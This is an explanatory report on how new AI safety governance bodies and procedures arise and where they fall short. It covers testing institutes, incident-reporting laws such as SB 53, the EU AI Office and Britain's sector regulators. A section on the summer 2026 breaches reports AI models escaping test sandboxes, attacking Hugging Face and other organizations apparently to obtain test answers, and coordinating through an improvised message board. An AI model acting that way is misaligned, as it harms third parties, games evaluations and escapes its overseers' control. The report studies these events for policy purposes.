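# New Institutions for AI Safety Governance: How They Arise, How They Work and What They Achieve

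## What is an institutional innovation in AI safety governance?

AI safety governance is the use of laws, public bodies, company rules and international agreements to try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the developers that train them, as distinct from firms that only use them. Since 2023, governments and companies have created many bodies and procedures for this work, such as public institutes that test models and requirements to report incidents. An institutional innovation is a new body, a new power for an existing body, or a new binding or routine procedure, created because existing arrangements were not enough.

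An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that assigns people powers, duties and procedures. Social scientists often use the term more broadly. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, adopts Crawford and Ostrom's definition of institutions as regular patterns of action based on rules, norms and shared strategies. Under that definition, engineers' habit of testing a model before release would already be an institution, whereas under the narrower one it becomes one when somebody has a duty to test.

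A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that law or a founding document gives it. Some mandates are narrow on purpose. World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared scientific account of AI risk, so *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence and makes no policy recommendations. An institutional gap exists where no existing body has the mandate, information, capacity or independence to handle a risk.

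Not every new document fills a gap in AI safety governance. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (July 2026) lists the Bletchley Declaration, the Hiroshima AI Process and several other sets of principles, but argues that nobody has settled who must make them work in practice. A new name does not fill a gap either. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The change gave no official any new power.

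### Four forms

The least disruptive form of institutional innovation gives an existing body a new power or task. For example, an executive order of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, a role in assessing AI models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models count as frontier models. The order gave the departments 60 days to act on this part (Federal Register, 2026). Similarly, the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

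A government can also create a new unit inside an existing body. The US testing institute, CAISSI, is a division of the Commerce Department. Testing institutes evaluate AI models but cannot themselves issue binding orders. A unit of this kind can recruit specialists without waiting for a new agency, but whoever controls the department can influence its work. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that CAISSI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

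The third form, a new public body, usually needs a statute or a treaty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. This form is sometimes hard to distinguish from a new unit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, that would each place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator would be a unit inside a department, but it would have legal powers that no testing institute has.

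The fourth form is a private body with a public role. One example is an independent verification organization (IVO), an expert body that government licenses or designates to check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on IVOs, whereas SAFE would have government evaluators do the testing. Another example is a self-regulatory organization, which an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members.

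A consultancy that tests a model for a paying developer is only a supplier until a law or agreement attaches some consequence to its findings. The voluntary accord that six AI firms signed with Trump in September 2026 is a borderline case. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). On 3 December its chairs and company leaders agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump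 AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Because the accord is nonbinding, the auditors will have a publicly agreed task but no statute behind it.

### New procedures without new bodies

Some innovations change what existing bodies and companies routinely do. For example, President Trump's June 2026 AI order set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026).

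The details of a procedure can matter as much as its existence. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the order gave evaluators 90 days, and that Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because developers could comply without delaying releases. That is an advantage for a voluntary scheme, but it leaves evaluators a third of the time. Outsiders cannot easily judge the result, since the White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

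Mandatory incident reporting is another example. California's law SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models to an existing state office.

Countries seem slower to set up procedures of this kind than to create organizations. Qiao and his co-authors assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in "institutions and organization". Fewer than 30% of the 24 had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would miss any confidential reporting channel. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that creating an office is easier than getting information to it.

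### What is new about the problem

New technologies have often led to new forms of governance. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) gives the railroad, the telegraph and social media as examples, the last of which led to algorithmic content moderation. Four features of frontier AI make the older forms of governance hard to reuse.

One challenge for AI governance is how fast capabilities grow. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A body that evaluates a model carefully may not finish until after the next model is released.

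A second feature is that a few developers hold most of the expertise and evidence. They know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. In other fields, a regulator might ask a university to repeat an experiment, but training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes independent replication unaffordable.

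Third, some of the risk comes from models that only the company itself uses. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than their public ones. A rule that takes effect when a model is released doesn't cover one that is already writing code or doing research inside the firm. The SAFE AI Act partly responds to this by requiring tests before internal as well as external deployment, if it is enacted.

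The last feature is the reach of a small number of models, which underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other sectors. One flaw can therefore appear in all of these sectors, and no sectoral regulator sees all of its effects. AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, extend the problem because they can act on third parties' systems. Nextgov/FCW reported in a September 2026 headline that OpenAI agents had accessed data of the US Census Bureau and the securities regulator and had tried to hack an Education Department website. Responsibility for such an event could fall to several agencies or to none. Assigning it across borders is even harder because the harm may occur in a country with no authority over the developer.

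Open release also complicates governance. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* argues that AI differs from other dangerous technologies because it combines rapid growth, uses in every field and nearly free proliferation. The paper also notes that "AI safety" means at least four things to different communities, which makes it hard to agree on what a new institution should do.

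### Pacing, control and evidence

The **pacing problem** is that technology changes faster than law, leaving some activities under rules that no longer fit them and others with no oversight at all. For example, some laws define frontier models by the computing power used in training. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computation when the model answers, so a model below the legal threshold may be more capable than the threshold implies. The NSA's benchmark is one way to address this, since officials can change a test faster than a legislature can change a statute, but outsiders can't check where a secret test sets the threshold. New institutions have a pacing problem too. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Commission's enforcement powers began two years later. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues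 consider its biggest weakness.

The **Collingridge dilemma**, which the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980, is that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes harder because people and firms adjust to the technology, and those with an interest in its continued use resist regulation.

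The same article shows that effective regulation is possible, although the dilemma, taken literally, would rule it out. Civilian nuclear power and aviation have had good safety records over the past forty years, even though Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of the dilemma. The article attributes these records to redundant safety systems, a limited number of facilities or standardized designs, and technically competent operators. Control has been harder where a risk works through a newly identified mechanism or depends on how people respond, or where the technology is diffuse and hard to define.

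The comparison with nuclear reactors only partly fits frontier AI. Few organizations train the most capable models, and they are technically competent, so control at the source looks feasible. But openly released models can be copied very easily, and researchers cannot yet give quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, as engineers must in mature safety-critical industries. The analogy therefore gives more support for controlling developers early than for expecting to control everyone else later. Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open, limiting entrenchment and making systems tolerant of error. For institutions, these favour rules that a later government can revise without starting again.

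The **evidence dilemma** is about when policymakers should act. According to Bengio and colleagues, those who act early, on thin evidence, may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma overlaps with Collingridge's argument that delay reduces the ability to act, but adds that people may be harmed during the wait.

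One response is to build institutions that start by producing evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) interpret SB 53 as such a scheme, in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain the means to check their claims. This lowers the risk of writing a bad technical rule into law. But the early evidence depends heavily on the companies under scrutiny, so the scheme's value depends on how well public bodies check it.

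### Proposed institutions and a timeline

Two further proposals, neither of them implemented, deal with risks that no single company or country controls. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for risk that builds up across the frontier industry, with oversight boards and sunset clauses to limit the coordinating body's power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor national regimes. Countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

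| Problem | Proposed institution | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outpace law | Regulator that can set standards and limit the rate of capability growth | Hashim and colleagues |
| Developers hold the evidence | Government evaluators inside companies, or independent verification organizations | Hashim and colleagues |
| Models in internal use escape release rules | Regulator with a duty to test before internal deployment | Hashim and colleagues |
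| Risk builds up across the industry | Sector-wide early-warning unit | *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* |
| Models and agents cross borders | International AI agency | *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* |
| Countries record failures differently | Network of institutes with common reporting standards | Atlantic Council |
| The field lacks shared concepts | Independent research institution with about 14 resident scholars | Technology Policy Institute |

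The first testing institutes date from November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley summit.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration | Qiao and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Developers make joint safety commitments at the Seoul summit | Qiao and colleagues |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts its AI Act | Qiao and colleagues |
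| February 2025 | Governments meet at the Paris summit | Bengio and colleagues |
| June 2025 | The US repurposes its AI Safety Institute, then less than two years old | Technology Policy Institute |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | Qiao and colleagues |
| 26 August 2025 | The UN sets terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | Qiao and colleagues |
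| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Ziosi and colleagues |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act enters into force | Qiao and colleagues |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary early access to models | Washington Examiner |
| July 2026 | The UN panel publishes a preliminary report; the Global Dialogue first meets | Qiao and colleagues |
| July 2026 | 29 countries agree to found the World AI Cooperation Organization | Qiao and colleagues |
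| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's enforcement powers begin | BISI |
| August 2026 | The White House finalizes a testing framework without publishing it | CBS News |
| 29 September 2026 | The White House unveils its accord with AI companies | Robles |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | CBS News |
| 8 November 2026 | The Associated Press reports White House involvement in CAISSI's work | PBS News |
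| Early December 2026 | Members of Congress present the SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act | Hashim and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | The task force and companies set the accord's first deadlines | Political Wire |

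## How do regulators find out that existing institutions are failing?

An institutional gap can lie in mandate, information, capacity or independence. A government that wants to close one needs to know which of the four is missing, because each calls for a different remedy. The diagnosis therefore asks four questions:

| Question | Typical sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does any body have the mandate? | The law excludes the event, or each agency points to another | Amend a law or create a body |
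| Does it receive the information? | Officials learn of events from the news | A reporting duty or a right to inspect |
| Does it have the staff and tools? | Reports arrive but nobody can assess them | Money, recruitment, testing equipment |
| Is it independent enough to act? | Staff have findings that they cannot publish or use | Protected appointments and funding, a duty to publish |

Regulators who misdiagnose a failure can choose a remedy that does little to fix it. Extra evaluators are of little use if developers don't have to tell the office anything, and a new reporting duty achieves little if only two analysts are there to read all the reports. One failure can also hide another. An office without legal powers may seem to have enough staff until it gains powers and needs people to use them.

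### The agent breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed test environment that should have had no direct internet access. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien report in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox around 9 July, and that from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

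Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, and announced its models' role on 21 July. A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's own technical account. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

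In the United States, California came closest to requiring that a public body be told about an event like the OpenAI sandbox escape. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. However, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The office also receives confidential summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Such a summary might have described the general danger, but not this event.

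Covino and his co-authors think the breach probably fell below the thresholds in Illinois and New York too, and they found no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents. California requires companies to disclose data breaches, but the duty falls on the company that was hacked. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The public relied on voluntary disclosure to learn about the breach.

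The EU has stronger formal rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission. The risks covered include loss of control and cyber offence. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, so lawyers dispute whether it applies.

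The AI Office also had the clearest power to act, but it gained that power only on 2 August, after the attack. It can demand information, evaluate a model directly and request access to source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). By late August the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October it sent requests about the breaches to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews reported that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible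 fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

American prosecutors may also have some power. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is less clear how a criminal law applies to an attack that nobody ordered.

Capacity and independence are harder to judge from outside. The Next Web put the EU unit with the new powers at 36 people, which is enough to send questionnaires but perhaps not to examine dozens of companies closely. In the United States, CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what its staff know.

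The United States and the EU therefore need different remedies. American law mostly lacked a duty to report, and more money for CAISSI would not create one. The EU had a reporting duty and a regulator, but it needs to settle whether the research exemption covers a test that ends up affecting other people's systems. If it does, the Commission has a problem with its mandate that hiring more staff will not solve.

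### What incidents reveal

Incidents can expose gaps that nobody had thought to look for, and they persuade legislators in a way that hypothetical cases rarely do. But the public record of them is late and selective. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is dated to the day OpenAI disclosed its role, ten days after the attack began. Regulators also cannot use a tracker that relies on public reports to find incidents that companies keep to themselves.

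The totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The rise could be due to more harm, wider use of AI or more press attention.

Regulators could learn more from near misses than from disasters, since near misses are presumably more common and happen earlier, but developers can hide them more easily. The day before OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. When KQED covered the breach, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Other developers may have had failures they did not disclose, since they had no general duty to make such events public.

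Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to use incidents more systematically by checking whether public accounts of AI failures contain any trace of the oversight called for by the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, which left 480. They then used automated analysis to search the reports and their metadata for signs, such as keywords about monitoring or recalls, of compliance with nine provisions. Each incident received one of four labels for each provision that applied: compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence.

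The results differ greatly between frameworks:

| Framework | Main result |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 77.1% of incidents show no evidence of the required monitoring after release |
| NIST framework | 48.8% show high alignment, largely because operators withdrew or suspended systems, typically after harm |
| GDPR | Of 219 applicable incidents, 3.7% are compliant, 4.1% non-compliant and 92.2% lack sufficient evidence |

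The last row shows why "insufficient evidence" needs its own label. Non-compliance means somebody had a duty and did not meet it, while insufficient evidence means the public record does not settle whether this happened. A hospital may have carefully assessed the privacy risks of an AI system and kept the assessment in its files, and reporters covering the system's later failure would have no reason to mention it. A regulator should respond to non-compliance with enforcement. If the evidence is insufficient, it first needs an inspection or a disclosure rule to find out what happened.

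The study sometimes treats missing evidence of compliance as non-compliance, as in its 77.1% figure for the AI Act. Many of the incidents also predate the Act, so the providers could not have broken it. The figure is better read as the share of incidents with no public trace of monitoring. The abstract's claim that 99.6% of incidents lack evidence of a data protection impact assessment has a similar weakness, because those assessments are usually internal documents. The provision that requires them is also not among the nine whose coding the paper explains.

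Mumtaz and her co-authors put most weight on a different result. Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the other 456. Under the AI Act's monitoring provision, 87.5% of the internally detected incidents were at least partly compliant, against 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and her co-authors warn that 24 is a small sample and that firms with good monitoring may be better run in general. The coding also counted the method of detection as one sign of monitoring, so part of the difference follows from the definition. The 5% share detected internally is probably too low, since a failure that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom reaches a public database.

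The study still gives regulators a reason not to rely on companies' own reports alone, because most of what the public knows about AI failures came from outsiders. Regulators cannot learn from any public database how much companies know and have not shared.

### What a reading of the law reveals

Legal gap analysis can be done before an accident happens. An analyst imagines an event, then checks who would have to report it, to whom, how soon, and what would happen if they did not. Schwab and colleagues did this for twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and the EU. They read the primary legal texts available by 30 July 2026, from statutes to national strategies, and recorded a provision as absent only after completing a predefined search.

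A survey of twenty jurisdictions found 27 provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report serious incidents, and confirmed that such a duty was absent in 78 cases. Ten of the jurisdictions have no such duty of their own, although an EU duty applies in France and Germany. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are in EU law and the third covers Brazilian courts. The AI Act's duty on providers of the most capable models is not among the three, because it requires a report "without undue delay" rather than within a fixed period.

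Several countries route AI reports through channels built for other purposes, such as reporting financial crime, cyberattacks or data breaches. This has advantages, because the regulator already has powers over the firms and the firms already know where to send a report. But the original reporting conditions still apply, so firms may not have to report even a serious AI incident if it involves no leak of personal data, service outage or suspicious transaction.

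South Korea has a general AI law with binding duties on developers, but the law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found there is in voluntary guidance for financial companies. A bank would therefore know whom to tell about a failing AI system, but neither text gives a developer a way to report that its agent escaped a test. Draft rules under consultation at the time may close part of this gap. A small change can repair such a gap, as in Israel, where the anti-money-laundering authority kept its existing channel but told firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

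The mapping covers 144 public bodies with some role in AI governance, about four in five of which existed before they took on that role. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those is a proposal in a Kenyan bill. No body in the sample has a mandate to combine reports from different developers, so if the same fault appeared in several companies' models, each regulator might see only a minor local problem.

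Legal texts are an imperfect guide to what happens in practice. Schwab and colleagues did not measure whether reports arrive or whether the bodies have the staff to read them. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI in their sample, but a Japanese expert told them that companies treat ministry guidance as mandatory. Reading only the statutes would therefore exaggerate the gap in Japan and understate it in a country that passes strict laws and ignores them. The study is also a working draft, and it leaves out national security rules and the two countries where most frontier models come from, the United States and China. For California, Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared the state's rules with the AI Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report.

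### Audits, inquiries, reviews and insiders

Government auditors can examine internal files and budgets that researchers never see, so they are well placed to find a shortage of staff or a neglected duty. But they usually judge an institution against its existing mandate, so an office that performs the wrong task efficiently may pass an audit.

Legislators can question the mandate itself. A question to the European Commission about its capacity on advanced models revealed that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. In August, members of the US Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports. Covino and his co-authors want Congress to ask every frontier developer how often an internal model acted outside its authorized limits in the past year, and how many of those events the company disclosed to anyone. The answers would provide a total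 count of these events, which incident databases lack. But inquiries depend on political attention, which tends to come after an event and fade before the next one.

A review clause makes officials look at a law even when nothing has gone wrong. SB 53, for example, directs a state department to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027. The drafters of such a clause have to guess which parts of the law will become outdated. The definition that mattered in July 2026 was that of a critical safety incident, which a review of the frontier model definition would not cover. Fixed dates also run into the pacing problem, because the technology can change between reviews.

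Whistleblowers can report what no outsider would think to ask about. The public learned of the White House's informal role at CAISSI from two former officials, who wanted anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Media reports also suggest that people had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like the July breach. But a tip is often one person's partial view, and the regulator that receives it may have no power to check it. Tips also depend on someone thinking that something is wrong. The OpenAI staff who saw the alert in June judged that the evaluation could continue, and nothing in the published account suggests that they thought they were concealing a danger.

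### Forecasts and missing analysis

Horizon scanning, the organized search for early signs of future problems, is the only one of these methods that can find a gap before any event, law or complaint exists. People in the industry had foreseen this kind of attack. Hugging Face wrote that it matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, and Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about working there on the question of models cheating their way through company infrastructure. But the forecasts assigned no duties, which made them easy to agree with and ignore, and they did not lead to a rule that made anyone responsible for reporting such an escape.

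The Technology Policy Institute's March 2026 paper, by its president Scott Wallsten, argues that governments lack basic analysis and describes three gaps. Few studies estimate whether summits, codes of conduct or testing institutes have changed what developers do. Most methods for verifying developers' conduct, such as monitoring large training runs, are unvalidated proposals. Formal models of competition between AI developers and between states have little data behind them. Wallsten considers this last gap the most serious, because policymakers lack concepts comparable to those, such as deterrence, that made it possible to discuss nuclear strategy.

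The four-part diagnosis does not cover whether a rule works. A regulator could have a clear mandate, full information, good staff and complete independence, and still enforce a rule that does nothing. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but Wallsten notes that there is no evidence to show whether these frameworks reduce risk.

Wallsten also plausibly argues that existing bodies fail to notice because their work drifts toward what they can measure and report. Testing institutes test models because testing produces results, whether or not the greatest uncertainty is about models. Small outside teams have done careful work on companies' safety policies but lack the money or staff to repeat it every year. Wallsten proposes an independent research institution with a budget of about $12 million a year. Among other things, it would analyse governance failures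 after they happen and establish facts that all sides could accept.

The proposal is less convincing about what access the institution would need. Wallsten argues that it would not need proprietary models or data, since its questions concern actors and incentives. That may be true for studying competition, but it seems wrong for investigating accidents. Perhaps the most revealing fact about the July breach is the alert of 27 June, which outsiders know about because OpenAI published an account. An institution with no right to see company records would have had to wait for that account.

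### Does an accident show that an institution failed?

The breaches show that harm occurred, but they do not prove that regulation failed. Aircraft sometimes crash under competent regulators, and no regulator can aim for zero risk, because preventing the last few accidents would cost too much. A legislature that treats every AI incident as an institutional failure will create bodies it does not need, and may design them around one unusual event.

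The objection is partly persuasive here. The OECD's entry reports no theft of customer data, so the harm seems to have been limited. Better reporting also might not have prevented the attack. Even if SB 53 had covered safety evaluations and the alert of 27 June had counted as the discovery of an incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, until 12 July, a day after the attack began. OpenAI could therefore have met the deadline without telling the state before the attack began. The state might also have been unable to stop the test.

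The case that institutions failed has to rest on other facts. OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the attack, and probably no American law required it to tell a regulator, then or later. Before July, SB 53 already excluded safety evaluations. That exclusion would be just as much of a gap if the sandbox had held, and a careful reader of the statute could have found it in January. The accident mattered mainly because it showed that the excluded events can harm a third party.

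Even then, a gap can be deliberate. A developer that has to report every alarming test result has a reason to run fewer tests, so lawmakers might sensibly exempt testing. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still considers the law strong but says the work is not done. If lawmakers exempted testing deliberately, it would be useful to ask whether they would do so again now that a test has ended in an attack on another company.

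The same caution applies to a year without public incidents, which might reflect good control, luck or companies not disclosing incidents. A regulator that investigates only the companies that come forward gives the others a reason to stay silent. The Commission's decision to question more than 30 companies, including many with no known breach, at least reduces that incentive.

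## When is a new body better than changing an old one?

A government that finds an institutional gap can give the missing power, money or staff to an existing body or set up a new one. In AI policy, the choice is usually between a dedicated AI agency and existing regulators, such as those for medicines, banking and data protection.

### The case for each

Existing regulators know their sectors. A medicines regulator has seen how diagnostic tools fail and how those failures affect patients, and it can often already order an unsafe product off the market. A new agency would need a statute, a budget, staff and rules before it could do the same. A UK minister made this case to the House of Lords in July 2026, arguing that "context-specific regulation" takes account of the issues that arise when a particular sector adopts AI, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*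 (2026). The Atlantic Council similarly thinks there are enough international bodies but that they lack ways to cooperate.

One argument for a dedicated agency is that few people can evaluate a frontier model, and spreading them over a dozen regulators may leave each with too few to do the work. A single agency also gives ministers and the public one body to hold responsible. If safety is its only mission, it doesn't have to weigh safety against another goal, such as promoting the industry.

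Sector regulators also tend to supervise the firms that use AI, while developers make many of the decisions that affect safety. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers are too free to pass legal liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The committee also found that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms, but none coordinates the others.

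A dedicated agency's remit would still overlap with those of other regulators. If a hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice, the AI agency and the medicines regulator could both claim the case, or each could leave it to the other. One agency is also easier to lobby than twelve.

Some proposals combine existing regulators with more central support or oversight. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises the sector approach as adaptable, but adds that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise, and that frontier AI may need a more centralized approach. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* reports that a House of Lords committee wanted some existing regulators to gain powers to investigate and impose sanctions, with support from central teams.

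### Britain's sector regulators, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Britain's Conservative government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators oversee AI within their own remits, instead of creating a new AI regulator, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*. The government gave them five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and transparency, but no new powers to enforce them.

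According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the government later said it would legislate if existing measures were no longer adequate and it had found a targeted remedy, if it doubted that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. In May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still called the sector approach right in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, but Gilbert + Tobin's lawyers read the committee's report as a sign that the approach was unravelling.

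Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It has not introduced such a law, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). *UK AI regulation* (RPC, 2026) reports that observers expected a bill in late 2024, but no draft has appeared, apparently because the government wanted to stay aligned with the United States. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but as of October they had not used this power.

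Some people who worry that regulators hold AI back have also pushed for a central system, so a dedicated body is not always the stricter option. Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who wrote the government's AI action plan, recommended centralizing if sector regulators did too little to promote innovation, Out-Law reported in *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*.

By December 2026 the sector regulators still oversaw the uses of AI, but no British body had clear authority over the developers of frontier models. Ministers had mostly added to existing arrangements. In *The UK has everything it needs to regulate AI. So will it?*, Hersey (2026) described a slow series of small changes and repeated refusals to do anything larger. Four regulators coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which Lewis Silkin (2026) considers important because the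 government is still deciding on its direction (*DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026*). In May the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let departments revise or repeal rules they consider outdated (Bacudo, 2026, *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*).

According to ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill relies on 12 regulators, which could recover the full cost of their work under it from the firms they oversee. In the July debate, one peer called the expansion of regulators' powers and workload extremely significant and asked whether they would have the skills to cope. The minister pointed to the new fees and to advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Fees can pay for specialists but don't increase the number available to hire.

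The agent breaches of summer 2026 increased pressure on the UK government to regulate AI. On 4 September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later the human rights committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or halt a deployment, and of any duty to report incidents. The committee also pointed out that the AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's testing institute, is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation.

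Ministers have conceded part of the argument. A spokesperson said in September that nobody should assume the existing framework will always suffice (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, Narayan told Parliament that Britain cannot rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), which nearly meets the earlier government's condition about voluntary measures. Narayan also announced work on a specialist response to incidents involving AI agents, and said ministers were considering how the cyber bill could help identify near misses. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

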